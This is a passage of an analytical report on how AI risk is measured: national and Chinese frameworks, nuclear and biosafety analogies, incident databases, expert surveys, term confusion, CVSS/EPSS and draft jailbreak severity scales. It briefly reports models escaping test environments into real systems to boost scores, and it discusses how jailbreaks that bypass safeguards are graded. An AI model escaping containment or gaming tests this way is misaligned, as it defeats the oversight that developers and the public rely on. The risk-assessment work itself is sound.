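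The application scenario, or what people use the system for, gives a rough idea of intensity, because a mistake during surgery can do far more damage to a person than a bad song recommendation. The scale of application, or how widely people use the system, gives a rough idea of breadth. The level of intelligence doesn't correspond to a single quantity, because a more capable system might make fewer mistakes, which lowers the likelihood of an accident, but might also do more damage if someone misused it.

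Likelihood is not one of the named criteria, although the wording allows for others. It may still enter indirectly, through scale of use. If a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice once in a million conversations, this will probably never happen at a hospital that holds 10,000 conversations a year, but it will happen about 500 times a year at a national service that holds 500 million.

A regulator can assess all three criteria without predicting a disaster. It can check whether a system is used in a hospital, count its users and test its abilities. This is an advantage over a scheme that requires estimating the yearly probability of a kind of disaster that has never happened.

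Scale of application is a weak measure of breadth because the number of users can be very different from the number of victims. A model with a single user would have the smallest possible scale of application, but if that user were a terrorist who got expert help with a pathogen, there could be millions of victims. TC260 describes models that broke out of isolated test environments and entered real outside systems to improve their test scores. A model can do that before it has any public users. Its level of intelligence might still put it in a high grade, but that criterion would then be making up for a misleading measure of breadth.

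The framework's concerns extend well beyond widely used products. It states that AI agents could cause large cyber incidents without warning, and it lists threats to human survival among the risks that need prompt action. It also calls for research into shared principles for dealing with catastrophic AI risks.

### A method that keeps the quantities apart

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has a method called HUDERIA for assessing how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. HUDERIA separately rates scale (how serious the harm is), scope (how many people it affects), probability and reversibility. The first three correspond to intensity, breadth and likelihood.

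Suppose a city uses software to detect benefit fraud, and the software wrongly stops payments to 3,000 families. The scale depends on what each family loses, which might be a month's rent. The scope is 3,000 families. The harm may be only partly reversible, because back payments can replace the money but may not undo an eviction. The probability is the chance of such an error over a chosen period. The city could estimate it from its records of successful appeals.

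Separate ratings are more helpful than a single score, such as 4 out of 5, because they point to different remedies. The city could reduce the scale of the harm by continuing to pay rent while it investigates, or the scope by trying the software in one district first. The method is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, which can contribute to thousands of different harms, each needing four ratings.

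### A proposed AI hazard scale for the United States

An unsigned US proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), objects to companies deciding for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough. Instead, NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would set common AI hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with required safeguards at each level. The agencies would have to test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months, along with a plan for implementing them.

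The proposal offers two models for its levels: the Department of Energy's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). It does not define the levels themselves.

The three main nuclear categories depend on how far significant harm could reach if radioactive material escaped: beyond the site (Category 1), within the site (Category 2), or only close to the source (Category 3). Assessors assume nothing limits the release, so installing a better alarm does not move a facility to a lower category.

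The four biosafety levels specify precautions for laboratory work, from basic hygiene at level 1 to sealed laboratories and full-body suits at level 4. To choose a level, a laboratory considers how severe a disease is, how easily it spreads, whether a vaccine or treatment exists, and what the work involves. Likelihood has some influence, because workers are more likely to be infected if a germ spreads through the air or a procedure creates a fine spray.

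Both scales nevertheless grade mainly what could happen if containment failed, not how often it fails. Suppose an uncontrolled release from either of two nuclear facilities would kill 10,000 people. The yearly chance of a release is 1 in 1,000 at the first and 1 in 1 million at the second. The expected deaths are therefore 10 a year at the first and 0.01 at the second, but both facilities belong in the same category.

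The category deliberately leaves out how likely an accident is. It determines how strong the safeguards must be, and the safeguards are supposed to make an accident unlikely. If a good safety record could lower the category, a facility might be allowed to remove the protections that had produced the record. Officials can also set the category without estimating the accident rate, which would be useful for AI.

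#### Would the comparison work for AI?

Developers already do something similar. Anthropic loosely modelled its 2023 safety levels on biosafety levels, and Google tests what a model could do without safeguards before it considers the remaining risk. The main change under the proposal is that the government would set the levels and apply the same ones to every company. Whether a model counts as dangerous would then no longer depend on how each company words its policy.

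AI hazards are harder to measure than nuclear ones. An inspector can weigh the plutonium in a building and calculate how far it might spread, but the danger from a model depends on who uses it, what tools they connect to it, and whether testers have found everything it can do. A model's level might therefore have to rise after release, even if its weights have not changed.

A thief who steals a model's weights can copy them without limit, and the developer has no way to get them back. This strengthens the case for grading a model by what it could do without safeguards, because a single theft might remove them.

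Real incidents could test only part of the scale. They could show whether officials had put models involved in minor break-ins at a sensible level, but they can't yet test the top of the scale because there has been no AI-enabled pandemic. Harmless escapes from test environments show mainly that containment can fail, which this kind of scale does not grade.

Likelihood would have to enter later, when examiners assess safeguards. The proposal also calls for federal examiners to work inside the companies that build the most advanced models, with full access to facilities and models. They would test whether the safeguards matched each model's risk and protected the model from theft and misuse. An examiner who approves a safeguard has to decide how often it may fail, and the proposal sets no maximum failure rate.

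The schemes treat the three quantities as follows:

| Scheme | Intensity | Breadth | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK National Risk Register | Merged into the impact score | Merged into the impact score | Scored from 1 to 5 |
| China's Framework 3.0 | Indirect, through the application scenario | Indirect, through the number of users | Not a named criterion |
| HUDERIA | Rated as scale | Rated as scope | Rated as probability |
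| US nuclear hazard categories | Merged into the consequences of a release | Merged into the consequences, mainly as distance | Left out |
| US biosafety levels | Considered through the severity of the disease | Considered through how easily it spreads | Partly considered, through the risk of infection at work |

### The unpublished White House framework

The US government has a framework for reviewing frontier models before their wider release, but has not published the details. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported on 5 August that the administration was working with companies on secret safety measures, and that lawmakers had criticised its strategy as "ad-hoc". IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms* reported that the White House had shared high-level details with a handful of technology companies. Civil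 society groups wrote to demand the terms of the review, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain the framework under freedom of information law.

The framework was still secret on 6 October, when *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported Democrats' latest attempt to get answers. Keeping some of the tests secret is reasonable, because a detailed biological weapons test could help an attacker, but secrecy about the rating rules is harder to justify. The UK publishes its likelihood bands and its scores for chemical, biological and nuclear attacks while keeping some highly sensitive scenarios out of the register.

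## What do incident databases and expert surveys measure?

Incident databases count harms that somebody noticed and wrote about. Most contain more detail about the kind of harm than about its intensity or breadth. Expert surveys cover harms that have not happened yet, but the probabilities they report are the experts' opinions. Neither source measures the chance that a particular use of AI will hurt someone.

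### How cases get into the databases

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of AI incident reports run by a nonprofit, the Responsible AI Collaborative. Anyone can nominate a news story, academic paper or other public report, and the Collaborative also searches for cases itself. In June 2023 the database held more than 2,500 reports of over 540 incidents, according to *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023). MIT's *How is AI harming us?* has since classified 1,600 of the database's incidents.

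The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, built an automated monitor of AI incidents and hazards. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. Another model reads three articles about each event and records the type of harm, its severity, the groups affected and the country. The OECD puts the output at around 10 incidents and hazards a day in one passage and around 30 in another.

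The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) database covers algorithms in general as well as AI. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) used a set of AIAAIC cases that human experts annotated in March and April 2024. The annotators recorded which groups suffered, the kind of harm, and whether it was actual or only potential.

| Database | Intensity | People affected | Frequency |
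|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Depends on the coding scheme researchers apply | Number injured, under one scheme | Number of reported incidents |
| OECD monitor | A label chosen by a language model | Groups, such as workers | Number of news events |
| AIAAIC, in the annotated set | No level recorded | Groups, such as users or artists | Number of annotations |

### What counts as an incident?

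Hoffmann and Frase wrote the CSET AI Harm Framework at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), after a year in which annotators coded about 100 cases from the AI Incident Database. Under the framework, an AI harm has four elements: (1) an entity, such as a person or a company, that experiences (2) a harm or potential harm that (3) can be directly linked to (4) the behaviour of an AI system. The AI system need not be the only cause, but the harm must be one that would not have happened without it.

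This test excludes some accidents that involve AI. In 2017 a driverless metro train in Delhi hit a wall because staff had not set the brakes after maintenance. Hoffmann and Frase do not count this as an AI harm. They include the death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber in Arizona in 2018, because the car's AI struggled to classify jaywalkers as pedestrians and recognised the victim too late.

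The framework separates tangible harm, such as injury or lost money, from intangible harm, such as discrimination. It also separates harm that happened from harm that could have happened. If a self-driving car runs a red light and hits someone, that is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps clear at the last second, it is a near-miss. If the junction is empty, it is a harm issue that could lead to injury another time. These categories are the framework's closest equivalent to likelihood, but they don't include a probability.

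Hoffmann and Frase left severity and spread, their word for breadth, to future work, but their version of the framework for the AI Incident Database records how many people were injured. Another set of fields, in the database's *CSETv0*, includes "overall severity of harm".

The OECD grades events more directly. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, propose four main categories:

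- **Hazard:** an event that could plausibly lead to an AI incident, including a near miss.
- **Incident:** an event in which AI directly or indirectly harms people's health, disrupts critical infrastructure, violates rights, or harms property, communities or the environment.
- **Serious incident:** an event that causes a death or a serious form of one of those harms, closely following the EU AI Act's definition.
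- **Disaster:** a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its ability to cope with its own resources.

Breadth matters mainly for the top category, and even that category depends on how well a community can cope rather than how many people suffer. A failure that leaves 5,000 people without water could be a disaster in a remote town but manageable in a large city.

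Perset and Aranda also allow small incidents to add up to a serious one, whereas California's law on catastrophic risk requires a single incident. They leave the meaning of "serious" to each jurisdiction, so two countries could apply the same definitions and report different totals.

### Coding the Dutch benefits scandal

In 2018 journalists revealed that the Dutch tax authority had used a risk-prediction system that wrongly flagged thousands of families for childcare-benefit fraud. The authority stopped their payments, which pushed thousands of households into debt. The system treated a second nationality as a high-risk factor, so it flagged immigrant families disproportionately often.

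| Question | CSET's scheme for the AI Incident Database | OECD's definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Did harm happen? | Yes, for the lost money. For discrimination, the scheme does not separate actual from potential harm | Yes, so this is an incident and not just a hazard |
| What kind? | Financial loss (tangible) and differential treatment (intangible) | Harm to property, which includes financial harm, and a violation of rights |
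| How bad? | No level | A serious incident, if the assessor considers either harm serious |
| Does the number of families change the category? | No | Only if it makes the harm serious or a disaster |

The schemes differ most on intensity. If the software had wrongly cost one immigrant family a month's payments, the CSET categories would be the same, but the OECD label would probably drop to an ordinary incident. An assessor who treated the affected families as a community might call the real scandal a disaster, while one who looked at the Netherlands as a whole probably would not.

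MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* adds the missing severity ratings. It uses a language model to rate each case in the AI Incident Database in 13 categories of harm, on five levels from negligible to catastrophic. The Dutch case would get separate ratings for financial loss and discrimination. Because "negligible" includes cases with no reported harm of that type, a low rating may only mean that no journalist investigated that harm.

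MIT says its classifier agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. That is less reassuring if experts often disagree, and research cited by Vei and colleagues found that editors of the AI Incident Database often gave the same incident different severity ratings, partly because the reports were incomplete.

### Why a count of reports is not a likelihood

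The number of entries in a database depends on how much people use AI and how often harms get reported, as well as on how dangerous the systems are:

entries = number of uses × chance of harm per use × share of harms that reach the database.

Incident databases do not record how many times a system was used or what share of incidents was reported, so nobody can calculate the rate of harm from the entries alone. Suppose a database contains 40 wrongful rejections by a hiring tool that has made 2 million decisions. If one wrongful rejection in ten reaches the database, the tool has made about 400, or one in every 5,000 decisions. If only one in a hundred does, it has made about 4,000, or one in every 500.

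Trends in incident counts also depend on how much AI is used. If entries double while AI use triples, the chance of harm per use has fallen by a third, assuming reporting stays the same. The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC both grew rapidly in the years before 2023, but Hoffmann and Frase note that their totals differ substantially, probably because they define harm and collect cases differently.

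Press coverage also affects which incidents the databases include. In 2023, more than 99% of the reports in the AI Incident Database were in English, and Hoffmann and Frase thought it probably had too many newsworthy harms and too few harms that occurred before a product's release. The OECD acknowledges that its monitor probably contains only a subset of the world's incidents. The monitor collects articles for four days after an event, and later articles are likely to become separate entries, so an incident that stays in the news longer may be counted more than once.

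OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage. A harm's share can fall without the harm becoming rarer. If privacy cases rise from 20 out of 100 to 30 out of 300, their share halves while their number grows by 50%.

The number of people affected also varies greatly between entries. The Uber crash killed one person and the Dutch scandal harmed thousands of families, yet each counts as one incident. A harmful post that reached ten million people could also count as one. The number of entries therefore doesn't measure how many victims or harmful decisions there were.

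Finally, incident databases leave out harms that have never happened, so they cannot show how likely an AI-enabled pandemic is. Near misses help a little, but someone has to notice and publish them, and developers have reasons not to disclose them.

Databases are still good evidence that a kind of harm is possible and of how it happened. Someone planning to use AI in a benefits office can learn from the Dutch case without knowing how common such failures are. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025) sets out 29 criteria, which should make cases easier to compare. Calculating rates would also require companies to publish how often people use their systems.

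### Ranking harms by who suffers them

*AI Harmonics* tries to rank kinds of harm without assigning a number to each injury. Vei and colleagues took 816 annotations from AIAAIC, which outnumber the incidents because several experts could annotate the same one. They counted how often each of nine groups appeared under each kind of harm.

They then ranked the groups by "severity", from artists and content creators at 1, through subjects, businesses, investors, workers, users, vulnerable groups and government, to the general public at 9. The order was only an illustration, and anyone applying the method can choose their own. Under this order, a minor inconvenience to the general public has a higher severity than the death of an artist, because the ranking depends on who is harmed and ignores how badly.

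The score for each kind of harm is the area under a curve, which works out to a simple formula:

score = (average rank of the groups affected − 0.5) ÷ 9.

Political and economic harm scored highest, at 0.85, which corresponds to an average rank of about 8.2. Physical harm and psychological harm each scored 0.73, and financial and business harm scored lowest, at 0.51. Political and economic harm came first because it mostly affected the groups at the top of the list. The researchers did not compare how badly a political harm affects each person with how badly a broken leg does.

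The formula doesn't really measure how concentrated harm is, although Vei and colleagues describe the score that way. If every case of some harm affected only artists, the harm would be as concentrated as possible, but its score would be (1 − 0.5) ÷ 9 = 0.06, the lowest available.

The ranking of harms barely changed when the researchers made up to five random swaps in the order of the groups, with rank correlations of at least 0.97. But with a completely different order, the score for political and economic harm could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.86. The ranking is therefore stable if people roughly agree on whose suffering matters most, but that agreement is hard to reach.

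### What 272 experts expected

Surveys can cover events that no database contains. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

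Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, based on how likely they thought each level of harm was over the next five years. An expert might put 10 points on negligible, 20 on minor, 30 on substantial, 25 on severe and 15 on catastrophic. That expert would be estimating a 15% chance of catastrophe and an average severity of 3.15 out of 5.

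Unlike the UK's National Risk Register, which gives the likelihood of one chosen scenario per risk, this method shows how likely experts think each size of harm is. This helps readers distinguish a risk that is probably moderate from one that is probably minor but has a small chance of being very severe. Averaging the severity levels hides that difference and treats the steps between levels as equal.

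The experts did this twice. In the "business as usual" scenario, governments and companies add no new AI-specific protections. In the other, they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. These were the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic measures |
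|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics, such as a race between developers | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |

The order within this group means little, since the averages differ by at most 0.05. The estimated chances of catastrophe differ more, but they are also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 15.1% to 27.5% for weapons and cyberattacks.

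Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. With pragmatic measures, they still gave every risk at least a 5% chance, and five stayed above 10%: the three at 11% or 12% in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%).

These numbers should not be combined into one chance of disaster, because the risks overlap and would probably occur together. An AI-assisted biological weapon, for example, could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Treating 18 risks with a 10% chance each as independent would give a 1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 85% chance of at least one catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues do not estimate a combined probability and warn against inferring that it is high.

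A separate question let all the experts choose the three risks that worried them most, including risks outside their specialism. They chose weapons and cyberattacks most often (26.8%), followed by centralisation of power (23.5%). Overreliance on AI ranked eighth on this list but twentieth by severity. People may worry about a harm because it seems common or personally relevant, even if they don't expect it to be catastrophic.

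There are good reasons to suspect the probabilities are too high. Saeri and colleagues point out that their panelists were specialists in AI risk, who may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. Forecasters in earlier tournaments put the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, but their threshold was far higher, for example 800 million deaths instead of 1 million. However, the panel answered in late 2025, and AI has advanced quickly since then.

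### Are the severity levels comparable?

The survey's scale covers ten areas of harm, three of which appear below. Saeri and colleagues adapted it partly from the CSET framework, which is also the basis for MIT's tracker.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
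| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or permanent authoritarian rule |

The physical-harm levels are very wide. The Uber crash, which killed one person, would get the same rating as an accident that killed 99. The two Boeing 737 Max crashes, which Hoffmann and Frase list as harm involving an algorithmic system, killed 346 people and would get the same rating as a pandemic that killed 900,000.

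The columns also imply inconsistent exchange rates between lives and money. One casualty corresponds to $1 million at the bottom of level 3, while a million deaths correspond to $10 billion, or $10,000 each, at the top of level 4. At the bottom of level 5, each death corresponds to about $100,000, a thousandth of the $100 million implied by the lowest reading of OpenAI's definition of severe harm. As a result, a financial crash that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would be rated catastrophic, while the pandemic that killed 900,000 people would be rated only severe if experts looked at deaths alone.

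A 10% chance of catastrophe therefore does not mean a 10% chance of a million deaths, because some experts may have been thinking mainly of money, perhaps of losses that build up over the five years. One argued that pragmatic measures would struggle to keep losses from AI discrimination below $20 billion a year, which would add up to $100 billion over the period. Another expert could have given the same probability while imagining a single deadly attack.

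Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not be equivalent across areas, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. After test users said that $10 billion was too low for a catastrophe, the researchers raised the minimum to $100 billion but left the top of "severe" at $10 billion, so a $50 billion loss doesn't fall into any level.

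Ranking 24 such different risks requires a common scale, and the researchers tested theirs with six experts before using it. The scale shows reasonably well which risks worry specialists most. Separate probabilities for deaths, financial losses and political harm would be more useful for setting safeguards, because a developer could then see which kind of catastrophe the experts had in mind.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* rates individual past events, while the survey's experts predicted total harm over five years, including the effects of energy use that no single incident would show. Their results on environmental harm could therefore both be right, even though they seem to conflict. An earlier version of the tracker found only one incident with more than negligible direct environmental damage, whereas the experts gave environmental harm a 12% chance of becoming catastrophic even with pragmatic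 measures.

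## Which terms are inconsistent or misread?

"Critical" can describe an AI model's abilities, an incident that a company has to report, or a flaw in ordinary software. "Scale" can mean how badly each victim suffers, how many people use a system, or the total harm. Most of the documents are clear enough on their own, but the terms become confusing when someone compares two of them.

Two sources in the table below come from outside AI. The United Nations' 31 Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights cover what governments and companies should do about abuses. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed them unanimously in 2011, according to Shift, a nonprofit that helps companies apply them. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is a widely used method for grading software flaws from 0 to 10.

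| Word | Where | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | UN Guiding Principles | How grave the harm is (intensity) |
| Scale | OpenAI's governance framework | The whole size of a harm |
| Scale | China's Framework 3.0 | How widely people use a system |
| Scope | UN Guiding Principles | How many people are affected (breadth) |
| Scope | CVSS 3.0 and 3.1 | Whether a flaw affects other parts of a system |
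| Critical | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | The higher of two capability levels |
| Critical | Google's framework | The main capability threshold |
| Critical | California's SB 53 | A class of incident that developers must report |
| Critical | CVSS 3 and 4 | A score of 9.0 to 10.0 |
| High | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | The lower of two capability levels |
| High | CVSS 3 and 4 | A score of 7.0 to 8.9 |
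| High-risk | EU AI Act | A class of uses, such as screening job applicants |
| Tracked | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | A category of ability that OpenAI tests at every covered release |
| Tracked | Google's framework | The lower of two capability levels |
| Catastrophic | California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage |
| Catastrophic | Saeri and colleagues' survey | For physical harm, more than 1 million deaths |

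The two figures for "catastrophic" differ by a factor of 20,000, so a 10% chance of catastrophe is a very different risk under each definition.

### Scale and scope

Under the UN principles, the severity of a harm depends on its scale (how serious it is), its scope (how many people it affects) and how hard it is to put right. If a factory's solvents leave 12 workers with permanent lung damage, the harm is large in scale and small in scope. If the factory instead fails to pay 9,000 workers for a week of overtime, the scale is much smaller and the scope much larger. The Council of Europe's HUDERIA method uses "scale" and "scope" the same way.

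OpenAI considers "the scale and probability of harm" when it decides whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards. "Scale" presumably covers both how badly people are hurt and how many are hurt, since it would be strange to ignore either. But a human rights lawyer could read "scale" as intensity alone, and wonder why OpenAI had left out the number of victims.

"Scale" and "scope" can even swap meanings. If a company describes an incident as "large in scale but limited in scope", the lawyer will picture a few people with terrible injuries, while many other readers will picture a large number of people in one town or industry. Writing "12 people, permanent lung damage" avoids the ambiguity and is shorter.

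### Critical and High

OpenAI and Google both have a critical level, but they define it differently. Google's critical level for weapons covers models that help people with low to medium resources. This looks closer to OpenAI's High level, which covers help for novices, than to its Critical level, which covers new agents, and models that can make a weapon without human help. A model rated "critical" by Google and one rated only "high" by OpenAI could therefore have much the same abilities.

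In California law, a "critical safety incident" is an event, such as an injury caused by stolen model weights, and is unrelated to either company's level. OpenAI's decision to place its Astra model at Critical for cybersecurity in 2026 did not by itself require a report under this part of the law. But if someone steals the weights of a frontier model that is below High and a person is hurt as a result, the developer has a critical safety incident, even though its own framework rates the model as less dangerous.

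For software flaws, the meaning of "High" depends on the version of CVSS. NIST lists a High band of 7.0 to 10.0 for version 2, which had no Critical band. In versions 3 and 4, High stops at 8.9 and anything above that is Critical. A yearly count of High flaws could therefore drop when an organisation changed versions, even if the software was no safer.

EU law classifies an AI system as "high-risk" based on what people use it for. A hiring tool built on a small, old model is high-risk even if the model could never help anyone make a weapon. Using a model at OpenAI's High level for biology to plan meals is not high-risk in this sense.

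"Systemic" also has more than one meaning. In the EU AI Act, systemic risk is a legal category for the most capable general-purpose models. OpenAI's governance framework, which is written for both EU and California rules, uses "systemic" as shorthand for both that category and California's catastrophic risks. An economist might expect the term to mean the collapse of a whole system, such as a run on the banks.

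The US proposal *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* says AI has "no common measuring stick". Official hazard levels would help make words like "critical" consistent, provided companies gave up their own levels. Otherwise, readers would have one more set of labels to translate.

### Does a High model mean that disaster is likely?

OpenAI's earlier risk labels were easy to misread as estimates of likelihood. In September 2024, it rated its o1 model "medium" risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The rating meant that o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. A reader could take "medium" to mean a moderate chance of an attack, but OpenAI had not estimated how often anyone would use o1 this way.

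The 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework refers to High and Critical "capability", which is clearer. But OpenAI's governance framework still uses "risk tiers" for descriptions of what a model can do.

OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, from August 2025, also mixes risk with capability. Researchers took gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, and trained it to be as capable as possible at biology and cybersecurity, as a malicious user might. It still scored lower than o3 on tests of dangerous abilities, and OpenAI had placed o3 below its "High capability level for biorisk". The title uses the word "risks", but the researchers compared the models' abilities, not the chances of an attack.

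A capability level also describes a model before its developer adds safeguards, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) explains, so a model with a higher level can be safer once safeguards are in place. Suppose a High model would add 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of an attack, but its safeguards remove 95% of that, leaving 0.05 points. A model just below High would add 0.2 points, so its developer releases it without the same safeguards, and it adds four times as much risk as the High model.

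### What a CVSS score leaves out

People in computer security have had the same argument about severity and risk for years. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) starts with a base score, which combines how easy a flaw is to exploit with how much damage a successful attack could do. Ease of exploitation includes whether an attacker can reach the flaw over the internet or needs a password first. Damage includes exposing data, changing it or shutting a system down.

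A flaw gets the same base score wherever it occurs. If a hospital has the flaw on both the server that holds its patient records and an old laptop in a cupboard, the score is the same for both, although the hospital should fix the server first.

The *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), from FIRST, the nonprofit that maintains the system, states that the base score (CVSS-B) measures "Severity, not Risk". An organisation can add threat metrics, which cover whether attackers have a working way to exploit the flaw, and environmental metrics, which cover how much the affected system matters to that organisation. A T or an E in the score's name shows which of these the assessor used.

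If the assessor skips them, the calculation still produces a complete score from default values. In version 4.0, the default for threats assumes the worst case, that attackers are already exploiting the flaw. This is cautious, but an assessor who knows nothing about the likelihood of an attack gets the same score as one who knows that attacks are under way.

Vendors still blur severity and risk. Splunk's *CVSS*, a guide from a software company, says the score indicates a flaw's severity, then describes the metrics as a way "to evaluate the risk posed by a vulnerability". The second description has some basis, because a score that includes good threat and environmental information is much closer to a measure of risk, but most people see only the base score. According to Kaspersky's *All about CVSS*, versions 3.0 and 3.1 were meant to settle that CVSS measures severity, and version 4.0 is more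 useful to businesses but "still not a risk metric".

#### A separate score for likelihood

FIRST also runs the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that attackers somewhere will exploit a particular flaw in the next 30 days. It uses a statistical model trained on records of past attacks, and the estimates change daily as new evidence arrives. EPSS does not measure how much damage an attack would do.

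Suppose a company can fix only one of two flaws this week:

| | CVSS score | EPSS probability |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw A | 9.8 (Critical) | 0.2% |
| Flaw B | 7.5 (High) | 60% |

Attackers are 300 times as likely to exploit B, but anyone who treated CVSS as a risk score would fix A first. If the two flaws are equally likely to be used against this company once attackers begin exploiting them, A should come first only if an attack through it would do more than 300 times as much damage as one through B. That could be true if A is on the payment system and B is on the canteen's menu screen.

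The company can't calculate its risk by multiplying the CVSS and EPSS scores. A CVSS score of 9.8 isn't an amount of damage, and the base score already includes how easy a flaw is to exploit, so multiplying would count part of the likelihood twice. EPSS estimates the chance that a flaw will be exploited anywhere in the world, so the company still has to judge its own exposure.

EPSS is possible because security firms watch for attacks on thousands of known flaws and can check last month's predictions against what happened. AI developers have no such records for their most serious risks.

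### When a low risk could kill millions

When Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low" in August 2026, it meant that a disaster was unlikely, not that one would be small.

In CVSS, a Low flaw scores between 0.1 and 3.9 because it would do limited damage or be hard for an attacker to use. A security manager used to putting off fixes for Low flaws could easily put off dealing with a "low" AI risk too, even if the harm would kill millions.

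The UK's National Risk Register avoids this confusion by publishing likelihood and impact scores side by side. An emergency that scores 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact is clearly both unlikely and terrible. Developers could do the same in one sentence, such as "very unlikely, but could kill millions".

### How the jailbreak ratings work

A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past an AI model's safeguards. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system for jailbreaks in the style of CVSS. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) lists the system's dimensions as capability gains, scope and how easy a jailbreak is to deploy. Likelihood is not one of these, though people are presumably more likely to use a jailbreak that is easy to deploy.

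Anthropic, a member of the Forum, had published its own draft in July, which shows in more detail how such a rating can work. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, the draft is meant to help companies and governments discuss the risks when users bypass a model's restrictions. The draft grades cybersecurity jailbreaks on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Closest quantity |
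|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Marginal contribution to harm |
| Breadth of capability gain | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | Size of harm, partly |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack | Likelihood, indirectly |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain it | Likelihood, indirectly |

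Assessors score each axis and add up the points to get a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level from CJS-0 (None) to CJS-4 (Critical). If the capability gain is zero, they stop there and assign CJS-0. Otherwise, the total sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise, for example if no fix is likely soon or if the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with another one.

Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Adding points on such a scale has the same effect as multiplying the quantities they represent, so it is more sensible than it may look. For example, if each extra point triples the danger, two extra points make a jailbreak nine times as dangerous.

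The drawback is that a high score on one axis can offset low scores on others. A jailbreak that scores 4 for capability gain and 0 on everything else has the same total as one that scores 1 on each axis. The first could give experts highly dangerous new abilities, but only if they can find it and make it work. The second gives attackers a small advantage and is slightly easier to find and use. An assessor who thinks the first is worse would have to raise its level manually.

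"Breadth" here means the number of tasks a jailbreak works on, not the number of people it affects. A jailbreak that works on only one software flaw scores 0 for breadth, even if a billion devices have that flaw. Anthropic seems to have anticipated this, because one reason it gives for raising a jailbreak's level is that the jailbreak reveals a new critical flaw in widely used software.

The level can also change without any change in the model. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, which became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw then would have given attackers an ability no other tool offered, so it would have received a higher level. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would add nothing and score zero.

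The draft therefore covers more than severity in the usual sense, because two of its axes relate to how likely an attack is, much as the CVSS base score includes how easy a flaw is to exploit. But none of the axes measures the number of attackers or attempts, so a public jailbreak gets the top discoverability score whether five criminals or five thousand are using it.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* discusses the draft using the history of CVSS and EPSS. A jailbreak version of EPSS would need shared records of which jailbreaks attackers use. Developers already monitor their own models for misuse, so building one would be far easier than predicting a pandemic, but they would have to agree to pool their findings. Until they do, a jailbreak's level is best read as a measure of how much harm an attacker could do with it.

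### What people hear when they read "unlikely"

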